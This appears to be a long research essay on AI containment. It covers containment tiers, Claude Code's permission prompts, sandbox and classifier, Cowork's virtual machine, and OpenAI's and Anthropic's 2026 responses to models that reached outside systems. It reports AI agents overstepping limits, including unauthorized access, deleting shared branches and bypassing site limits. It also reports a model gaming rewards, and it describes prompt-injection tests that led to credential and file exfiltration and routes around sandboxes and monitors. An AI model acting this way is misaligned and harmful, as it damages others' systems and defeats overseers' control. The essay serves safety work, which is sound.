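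A boxed AI trying to improve itself has to hide the effort, and the most effective methods are hard to hide. For example, if it builds a model of itself to experiment on, its computing use more than doubles, which a monitor can easily detect. However, an AI that is already superintelligent might find a method that nobody would notice.

Turchin also wants to limit how often anyone uses the AI at full strength. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 1,000 safe uses in a row is about 90%. For 10,000 uses it falls to 37%, and for 100,000 it is less than 1 in 20,000. A thousand questions to an oracle might solve some very important problems. But Turchin counts every chess move or command to a robot as a use, so an agent that takes 100 actions per task would reach 1,000 uses after ten tasks.

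The model is deliberately idealized. Turchin ignores the cost of implementing the measures, and 50 of them would be an enormous burden even if each was cheap. The probabilities are also only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such barriers fail against a human-level AI that is trying to escape.

### Why heavy measures are still worth studying

Babcock and colleagues expect competition to stop most developers from using heavy containment, but their paper, *The AGI Containment Problem*, still treats it as a "gold standard". Teams can compare a lighter system with this standard to see how much protection they have given up. For example, a team that lets its AI write a full page accepts 2,400 times as much data as ten yes/no answers would carry.

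Heavy containment also protects a team that has underestimated the danger. In the earlier example of a $500m accident, medium containment removed three quarters of the risk for $3m a year, and heavy containment removed 95% of it for $20m a year. Suppose the team chooses medium because it thinks the yearly chance of the accident is 2%, when it is really 50%. Its expected yearly loss, including the cost of containment, is $65.5m, which is $33m more than under heavy containment. The opposite mistake, choosing heavy containment when the chance is really 2%, wastes only $15m a year.

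A team can't develop heavy measures at short notice. Babcock and colleagues list as an unsolved problem in the yes/no scheme how much information an AI can send before it can manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke need the same number to set their limit on message length. Experimenting on a superintelligent AI to find it would be risky, so researchers would have to study weaker systems first and allow a generous safety margin.

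A laboratory could do its ordinary development under medium containment and use heavy containment only for one especially dangerous test, limiting the model to ten yes/no answers. The severe loss of usability would then last for days instead of years. The model would still spend the rest of its time behind weaker barriers, so this helps only if the test is much more dangerous than the rest of the work.

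## Fitting containment to the way developers work

Developers may accept being limited to ten yes/no answers for a few days of dangerous testing. For the rest of the year they work under lighter containment, and they can usually get around a barrier that hinders their work. Babcock and colleagues therefore treat poor usability as a security problem.

### Why developers break their own containers

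Babcock and colleagues worry more about a container that works up to a point than about one that is useless from the first day, which nobody adopts. A researcher works well in the container until the project needs something it doesn't allow, then breaks something critical to security to get around the restriction. They don't explain why this is worse than having no container. The likely reason is that the researcher's colleagues still trust the container and run experiments they would never have run without one.

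They expect two main causes. The container may not work with AI researchers' tools and libraries, or it may be too tedious to configure. They propose that the people who build containers find out which tools researchers use, test those tools inside the container, and give prototypes to teams in every major branch of AI.

A cheap and reliable containment measure counts as medium if it conflicts with developers' tools. Engineers can make it light by fixing the conflict, without changing the barrier.

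Suppose a sandbox makes programs run 2% slower and also breaks the team's debugger, so each of ten developers loses 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. The lost time makes their work take about 9% longer. With the slowdown, the total is about 11%, just over the 10% border between light and medium. If an engineer spends two weeks making the debugger work, only the 2% remains and the sandbox is light. The ten developers together get back nearly seven hours a day, which makes up for the engineer's two weeks in 12 working days.

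Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the effort of setting up each way to isolate Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It rates the effort as high for a team that sets up its own virtual machine. For sessions in virtual machines that Anthropic runs, it rates the effort as "none", apart from a subscription and, for some work, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Both options isolate a full operating system, but Anthropic has already done the set-up work for everyone who uses the second.

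A measure can also move back up when developers change their tools, so somebody has to keep testing.

### Asking permission for every step

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and needs access to files, programs and the network to be very useful. It is a good test of the 2017 argument because Anthropic has changed the tool's containment several times and published figures on how people responded. These figures are better evidence of how developers behave than of how strong the barriers are, because Claude Code mostly tries to help its users, whereas Babcock and colleagues had a hostile AI in mind.

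At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of the requests, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Experienced users switched on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. They also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble.

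Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They evidently read the plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a request does.

An experiment described in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment where a mistake would not damage anything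 of their own, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Even so, permission requests alone seem unlikely to stop a dangerous agent.

Many developers also weakened the measure themselves, as the 2017 guidelines had predicted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created rules that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

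Permission requests are about the lightest form of containment to run, since they use almost no computing power and need no set-up, but they burden developers with interruptions.

### Drawing a boundary instead

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the company's next step, an operating-system sandbox around the commands that Claude Code runs. The agent can write inside the project folder without asking, but must ask before contacting a new website. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

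A sandbox improves both security and ease of use, which usually conflict, because it changes the decision the user has to make. With permission requests, a developer has to judge each command before it runs and may not foresee everything it will do. With a sandbox, the developer decides once which folders and websites the agent may use, and the operating system applies that decision to every command and any programs it starts. Most requests become unnecessary because the commands can no longer do much harm outside the project.

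The requests that remain should also get more attention. A developer who used to see 100 requests in a session would now see 16, far fewer than Anthropic's testers had seen by the time they almost stopped catching dangerous commands. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so the boundary provides most of the extra security.

A boundary also works when the user has been deceived. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague routine-looking instructions to paste into Claude Code, including a request to read the colleague's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had entered the instructions, the safeguards that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing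 traffic would have stopped the theft.

The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. An agent with free network access could send out any secret file it could read, and one with free file access could get around the network limits by changing the programs that enforce them.

### Tools that still don't fit

Anthropic's sandbox documentation shows that incompatible tools, the first cause of trouble, are still a problem. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and neither does Watchman, which some testing tools use to notice changed files. Most database drivers can't connect because they don't use the only route the sandbox allows for outgoing traffic. On Macs, several common tools for managing cloud services may fail to verify secure connections.

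Some of these problems have harmless solutions, such as running the tests without Watchman. For Docker and database clients, however, the recommended solution is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has all of the developer's access. A developer who uses Docker all day therefore has to choose between Docker and much of the protection. As a result, the same sandbox is light containment for one developer and medium for another on the same team.

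An exception can also allow more than it appears to. If a developer lets a particular script in the project folder run outside the sandbox, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the developer's full access.

Babcock and colleagues expected a frustrated researcher to break the container, but now the agent itself may try to. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Usually the user or an automatic check has to approve this. But if the user has already written a rule allowing the command, that rule also lets it run outside the sandbox without anyone being asked. A developer who wrote the rule to avoid interruptions may not realize this.

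This way out is reasonable in a product that helps people write software, but in a test of a dangerous model, it would let the model ask to leave its container. Anthropic provides a setting that turns it off, and teams that adapt the sandbox for testing should use that setting.

### Letting a second model approve

Sandboxes still need configuration, and any task that requires access to the network or the rest of the computer tends to weaken them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" and describes an alternative for people who would otherwise switch off permission requests. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in the user's place. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the classifier's approval.

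The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and blocks an action if uncertain. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about that action before deciding whether to allow it. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had done more than the user authorized. In one case that led to this work, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server.

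| Result | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Wrong blocks in a session of 200 ordinary actions | 17 | 0.8 |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable. A wrong block normally means only one more attempt, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If wrong blocks are independent, the first filter alone would wrongly block at least 20 actions in about a quarter of 200-action sessions. With both stages, almost no sessions would reach 20 wrong blocks, and about 45% would have none.

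The price is that more than twice as many overeager actions get through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.)

The 17% figure is rough because it rests on about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a larger sample collected in the same way would leave them out too.

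In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode did far better than people, blocking 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A tired human reviewer therefore adds almost nothing to the classifier, though one who saw only a few difficult cases might add more.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research to attack the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says that among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not account for all of that difference, since the people who adopt it may have been more productive already.

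Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and its documentation now lists auto mode as the normal starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The company says auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and still recommends human review of sensitive operations. Auto mode puts little burden on developers, but its classifier can make mistakes, and an action it approves can still reach everything the user can. Auto mode is therefore best run inside a sandbox, which limits the damage when the classifier approves a harmful action.

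### Cowork moves out of its virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Most of its users can't read computer commands, so there is little point in asking them to approve one. The first version therefore ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent could reach the work folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder, but no other files on the computer, and passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions, so neither user fatigue nor a deceptive instruction could lead to one.

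This strict design also put the agent's control loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the control loop out and kept only code execution inside.

Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and websites the agent's code can reach. That is plausible for the code, but the control loop now runs on the user's ordinary system, where a flaw in it could do more damage. Whether anything can grant an exception presumably depends on how well Anthropic has written that program, a question that didn't arise in the first design.

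Anthropic also moved the local add-ons, which connect Cowork to other software, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to inspect and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some couldn't work at all because they had to communicate with programs on the user's computer. Companies now have to decide which add-ons to trust, as they do with other software.

The virtual machine's stronger barrier also caused a problem for companies by making the agent harder to observe. Many companies run security software that monitors every computer for signs of an attack, and this software couldn't detect what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

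In October 2026 Anthropic moved the virtual machine off the user's computer. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an Anthropic employee's explanation that users disliked how the virtual machine used disk space and battery power and reduced speed, and how their work stopped when they closed their laptops. Each session now runs in its own virtual machine in the cloud, and Anthropic's desktop app fetches files from the user's computer. According to Anthropic's help page, the agent can reach those files only while the app is open.

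This last change didn't require Anthropic to weaken the barrier between the agent's code and the user's computer. It may even have strengthened it, because code that escaped from the virtual machine would no longer end up on the user's computer. But the files that the code works on must now be sent to the cloud, which some companies won't allow.

### Three products compared

Anthropic compares the designs of three products by their overhead, how much they rely on the user, and how much damage the agent could do. The third product, claude.ai, is a chat website that can also run code. In plain words, the comparison is as follows:

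| Product and barrier | Overhead | Reliance on the user | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai: a temporary software container on Anthropic's servers | Starting the container | None | Confined to the container, behind gVisor and the servers' own defences |
| Claude Code: an operating-system sandbox plus human approval | Very little delay | The user must understand commands | The project folder on the user's computer |
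| Cowork: a virtual machine, before the move to the cloud | Starting a whole virtual machine | None | The folder shared with the virtual machine |

Some of these entries describe the best case. Damage from Claude Code is confined to the project folder only if the sandbox is on and the developer has made no exceptions. Cowork still relies on users to choose a folder where they can tolerate damage. The comparison also leaves out what each agent can do. The claude.ai container is convenient and limits damage well, but code in it can't reach the user's files, and the container's own files last only for one session.

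Anthropic concludes that the barrier should depend on how well the user can supervise the agent. Developers can understand a command and quickly lose patience with a slow virtual machine, while office workers need a barrier that doesn't rely on their judgement. The testers' results suggest that even professionals supervise less well than Anthropic assumes. A laboratory could apply the same principle to its own staff, but it should choose the barrier based on how many dangerous commands they catch in a trial, not on their job titles.

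### A checklist

A team that is about to introduce a container, or wants to know why people avoid the one it has, can work through these points:

1. List the tools the team uses every day and run each of them inside the container before anyone has to depend on it.
2. Ask a new colleague to set it up from the instructions alone, and time how long it takes.
3. Put ordinary work inside the boundary, so that people have to approve something only when the AI needs to cross it.
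4. Keep passwords and access keys outside. The AI can't leak what it can't reach.
5. Make the system stop if the container fails to start.
6. Count the exceptions every month, including commands that run outside the container and sessions without it. If the number is rising, find out which tool is to blame and repair it.
7. Use widely tested barriers where possible, and concentrate reviews on the parts the team wrote itself. In Anthropic's products, the standard barriers held and the flaws were in the company's own additions.
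8. Write down what the container blocks and what runs outside it. Willison (2026) complains that the makers of sandboxes rarely do this thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

### When convenience hollows out security

Concessions to convenience can each be sensible and still leave an agent barely contained. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An optional setting lets sandboxed commands open other programs on a Mac, and Anthropic warns that those programs run outside the sandbox. A user who accepts the defaults and adds a few exceptions to get work done could wrongly believe that the agent is contained.

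Even a firewall exception that every user needs can be dangerous. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its firewall let that traffic through. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The firewall was working as designed. Anthropic has since added a check that rejects traffic that doesn't come from the user's own session.

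Closing some security holes barely inconveniences users. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker could hide a command in a shared project that ran as soon as a developer opened it. Claude Code now waits for the answer before loading the settings, and honest users hardly notice the change.

Where convenience and security conflict, a stricter container may protect less than a looser one if more developers turn it off. Suppose a strict sandbox stops 99% of harmful actions but 40% of developers disable it, while a looser one stops 90% and only 5% disable it. If harmful actions are equally common in everyone's sessions, the strict sandbox stops about 59% of all harmful actions and the looser one about 86%.

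That calculation works for accidents, but not for a capable AI that is trying to escape, which needs only one session without a sandbox or one careless exception. When a laboratory tests a model that might try to escape, individual developers shouldn't be able to switch off the sandbox or make their own exceptions. Anthropic's sandbox has settings that let an administrator require its use and limit some exceptions. Developers will still run into tools that don't work, so the laboratory also needs an engineer whose job is to fix them quickly.

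## Moving a research programme to stricter containment: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A laboratory that tightens its containment partway through a research programme has to move its work into new environments while keeping as much of it going as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, after their models reached systems they should not have, and both had to stop some research in the process.

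### OpenAI stops its work and sorts it

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models gained access to systems they should not have reached, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in any research cluster job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly". It then reviewed its workloads, such as training runs and evaluations, one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

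OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold in mid-August, while the company studied smaller ones. This delayed its next models, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

The new rules required stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code written by a model. They also covered software that a model's output could compromise, such as a program that reads and scores its answers. AISI has the same worry about Inspect. OpenAI arranged its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights for people and programs.

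OpenAI applied its strictest rules to Astra, to models specialized in hacking and to all other hacking-related work. Before July, its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their RL training, and it missed some other runs that used tools. OpenAI then required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. On August 7, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking ability, it added every other use of Astra with tools. By November, the monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

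OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. In mid-August, it had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads. The company did not quantify the "great cost and delays" that the new security standards caused.

### A second pause and a stored web

In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the incident to September 2, which would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before stopping. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives September 20, which fits the dates of the pause better.

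When training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access. They now search and browse a large number of web pages that OpenAI collected, indexed and stored. 程 explains that the company kept web tasks because its models need to practise finding information and using websites, and without those tasks their training would no longer resemble their later work.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes this "offline world" and a campaign in which the company's strongest models attack its containment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also tested the containment and said on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then, training had been running again for three weeks.

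During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no RL run on a leading model should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) sets out safeguards for three stages. Models in research stay in sandboxes, models in internal use undergo alignment tests and close monitoring, and released models need protection against large-scale misuse. Containment is strictest in the research stage because these models may not have finished their safety training.

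On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second halt time. If the August time limits for alerts and staff checks still apply, a run could continue for an hour before anyone ordered a halt, and the halt would be about 1% of the total delay. An automatic stop removes that hour, but only for the one event it covers.

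### Anthropic starts with security and ends with the web

Anthropic began tightening its security before any of its incidents came to light. In early April it put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its employees were using far more autonomous agents than its controls could handle. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. At the $40,000 a month per person assumed in the earlier worked example, three months of 150 engineers' time would cost $18m.

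One result is that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. In the same month, the company began a freeze of about a month on changes to its RL environments, the tasks and software in which it trains models. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. This was mainly quality control, but it is relevant to containment because a container also has to provide reliable checks.

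The April work largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began searching its own records. It stopped all hacking evaluations the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search found three of the four cases described earlier in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems.

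The hacking evaluations resumed with a new classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and had its unreleased models try to break out of the virtual machines.

Higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments stopped for several weeks. They needed a modified classifier, because a model under training might learn to evade the monitor instead of to behave well. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer classifier.

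Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some AI training because it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, September 1, 2026). The company had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had also taken actions it should not have on real websites. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

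Anthropic's October restriction was stricter than its August policy, under which hacking evaluations ran offline by default but Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions if it could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of bounds. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the October restriction covers all evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Taken literally, a guarantee is close to the 2017 standard for heavy containment, and perhaps no live connection can meet it. Anthropic will probably have to accept a weaker standard or keep its evaluations offline for a long time.

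### Classifying the measures

The 2016 definitions, which grade burden alone, and the 2017 definitions put some of these measures in different tiers.

| Measure | 2016 definition | 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping risky workloads (both laboratories) | Heavy | Heavy while it lasts |
| Stronger sandboxes and network isolation (both) | Heavy during the move, then medium | Medium once in place |
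| Blocking outgoing traffic by default (Anthropic) | Light, or medium if many jobs need exceptions | Light |
| Monitoring all internal tool use (OpenAI) | Medium | Medium |
| Classifier that blocks escape attempts (Anthropic) | Light for researchers once it works | Medium |
| Stored web pages for training (OpenAI) | Medium | Medium |
| No live web in internal evaluations (Anthropic) | Light for tests that never needed it, heavy for tests of live web use | Light for the former, no tier for the latter |
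| Central halt system (OpenAI) | Light | Light alone, but useful mainly with medium supervision |
| Safety documents before each RL run (OpenAI) | Medium | No tier |

Stopping a workload is the only measure that is clearly heavy under both definitions, because it severely hinders the work and a model that isn't running can't get around its containment. But a stopped model also can't be tested, so a pause only gives developers time to build something else.

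The definitions put Anthropic's classifier in different categories because it places little burden on researchers but is a form of real-time outside supervision, one of the 2017 examples of medium containment. They differ on the web restriction for another reason. A firewall is a standard example of light containment, but it makes a test impossible if the test is meant to show how well an agent books a flight on a real website. That burden is heavy in the 2016 sense. In the 2017 sense, the restriction is too burdensome to be medium and offers too little assurance to be heavy.

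OpenAI's offline training resembles the air-gapped data centre that Babcock and colleagues list as heavy containment, but there is no sign that it involves physical separation. The automatic stop would be unnecessary if a model could not reach the internet. METR and Redwood's findings also rule out the confidence that heavy containment requires.

A safety case could show which tier of the 2017 scheme a container belongs in, because a laboratory would use it to set out its reasons for trusting the barrier. Safety documents have no tier of their own, since they don't block anything. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation will be difficult.

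Neither set of definitions separates the burden of running a measure from the burden of introducing it. The new sandboxes may be only a modest burden now, but OpenAI stopped many workloads for weeks to install them. A project leader who plans only for the burden of running medium containment could be unprepared for a stoppage that feels as disruptive as heavy containment.

### What stored web pages cost and add

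A stored page contains the text an agent would have found, but it may not respond as the live site would. An agent can read a shop's stored price list, but it can't check whether an item is still in stock, place an order or deal with a rejected payment. Developers can build imitation sites for such tasks, but these take more work and probably produce fewer surprises than live sites. Stored pages also go out of date. If no page is newer than June, a model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

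Missing pages are another problem. Suppose an agent requests 20 pages during a task, and the store contains 98% of the pages that agents ask for. If the gaps are independent, the agent will get every page it requests in only about 67% of tasks. Raising coverage to 99.9% increases that share to about 98%.

Gaps in the stored pages may also make containment harder. Anthropic warns its testing partners that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the task, which makes them more likely to go out of bounds. It asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved before they run it. A team that uses stored pages should do the same, and check again whenever it changes them, or it may train its models to search for ways around the barrier.

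In return, the team gets tests it can repeat. On the live web, a model tested in March and another tested in April may get different pages, so their scores may differ because of the pages rather than the models. With stored pages, both models get the same material, and a team investigating a strange result can run the task again under the same conditions. The team can also leave out any page that reveals the answers to its tests.

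Stored pages also help isolate tests from each other, because an agent that can only read the store can't leave itself notes on an outside website. *The AGI Containment Problem* includes reproducibility, secure resets and isolation between tests among its six requirements, so the offline web may be better for some research than the live web, even apart from security.

A team training a model to find and compare information probably loses little by using a large offline store instead of the live internet. The store is much less suitable for measuring what an agent would do on real websites, because the team may underestimate both the agent's ability and the harm it could do. In July Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. A reasonable compromise would be to do nearly all the work offline and reserve live access for a few short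 tests, with a person watching and a firewall that allows only sites whose owners have agreed.

### A procedure for the move

The two laboratories followed roughly the same steps, and another team could follow them in this order:

1. Stop every workload that could cause the same kind of incident. This requires an up-to-date list of which jobs can run code, which can reach a network and which model each one uses. It also requires a way to halt them all, which the team should test in advance.
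2. Sort the stopped workloads by risk. OpenAI considered the model's ability, the task and access to tools. A weak model with no tools can usually carry on, while a model that is good at hacking should wait even if its task looks harmless.
3. Restore one narrow path for the function that most jobs need. For OpenAI this was running code. The path should have no internet access, and any job that needs more should stay stopped.
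4. Migrate the remaining jobs one at a time. OpenAI put safety work first, which makes sense because the team needs its results to judge whether the rest can resume. But safety tests often use models without their usual safeguards, so the first jobs to enter the new environment may also be among the most dangerous.
5. Attack the new defences before relying on them. Anthropic advises its partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Outside testers should try as well, since they may look where the team hasn't.
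6. Resume in stages, with written criteria for each job, and leave the rest paused.

Sorting workloads by what they need can save a lot of time. In an invented example, a laboratory has 60 workloads. Thirty neither run code nor use the internet, so they keep running throughout. Another 20 need only to run code, and they resume on the narrow path after a week. The last ten need full migration, and the engineers finish two a week. The 20 lose 20 workload-weeks and the ten lose 30, for a total of 50. If all 60 had waited five weeks for the last migration to finish, the laboratory would have lost 300.

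Before the July incident, OpenAI had already used a smaller version of this procedure. It paused internal use of a model that had taken actions its users didn't want, rebuilt the safeguards, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. Replaying past failures as the test in step five takes little work, but it covers only failures that someone has already noticed.

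IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI deliberately made the first version of those controls conservative and adjusted it later. This is the safer order for step six, because people complain within days about a rule that is too strict, while a rule that is too loose may go unnoticed until there is an incident.

A team may also have to undo some training, which wiping a sandbox can't do. In February, Anthropic saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was gaming its rewards. The company went back to a copy saved three days earlier and fixed the training environments before continuing. Laboratories that frequently save such copies will lose less work when they have to stop.

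### Whether the laboratories waited too long

On one reading of these events, both laboratories stayed with light containment because it was convenient. Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and that for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run that used tools. Both companies were trying to build very capable general systems well before July, and the 2017 guidelines intended medium containment for such developers.

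The other reading is that the companies were right to put off stricter containment until they had evidence of danger. It would have slowed years of work on models that could do little harm, and engineers might have built it against the wrong threats. Anthropic did act on early evidence in April, when it moved engineers to security because of Mythos's abilities. Serious incidents also seem to have been rare. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents.

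Waiting can be cheaper even when moving later costs more. Suppose a planned move to medium containment costs $10m, while an emergency move costs $20m because research has to stop. If there is a 30% chance that the laboratory will need the stricter containment within the planning period, waiting costs $6m on average, $4m less than moving now. But if the laboratory learns of the need through an incident, it also has to count the damage, including damage to other people. Waiting becomes the worse choice once that damage exceeds about $13m.

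The argument for waiting also depends on evidence arriving promptly, but Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for months. After reviewing what its models had done, OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A laboratory that defers containment until danger appears needs good monitoring from the start, because otherwise it may lack evidence of danger only because nobody has looked for it.

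The two readings fit different measures. Replacing the live web, migrating whole clusters and pausing the largest training runs were expensive, and a laboratory could reasonably have put them off until its models became good at hacking. By April 2026, Anthropic had evidence that Mythos was. Checking that a test environment is offline and stating clearly in the instructions which systems a model may touch both take little effort. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring and careful checks of internet access would have helped to reveal its problem sooner, and that some of the solutions might be simple. Delaying those measures would have saved little, and the laboratories should have had them in place before the first test.

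## Competition and the adoption of costly containment

Tighter containment slows a laboratory down, and rivals that don't tighten theirs can catch up. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, in a race, heavy measures "will likely be out of bounds", while medium ones have "a good chance of being taken by responsible researchers".

The further ahead a laboratory is, the more containment can slow its work without losing it the lead. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by 60 days and is about to start a 90-day training run. If monitoring added 20% to all of the run's computing and the laboratory used no extra machines, the run would take 108 days and the lead would shrink to 42 days. A container that doubled the length of the run would put the laboratory 30 days behind. One that made the run nine times longer would put it 660 days behind, yet could still count as medium under the 2017 definition,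 which therefore allows far too much slowdown for a close race.

### A model of the race

For their competitive scenario, Babcock and colleagues cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

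A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*, and enmity is *e*. The follower has two options:

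- It can stay back. The leader then wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected value is about *s* − *d*.

The follower stays back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety level at *d*/*e*, or chooses total safety if its lead *d* is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

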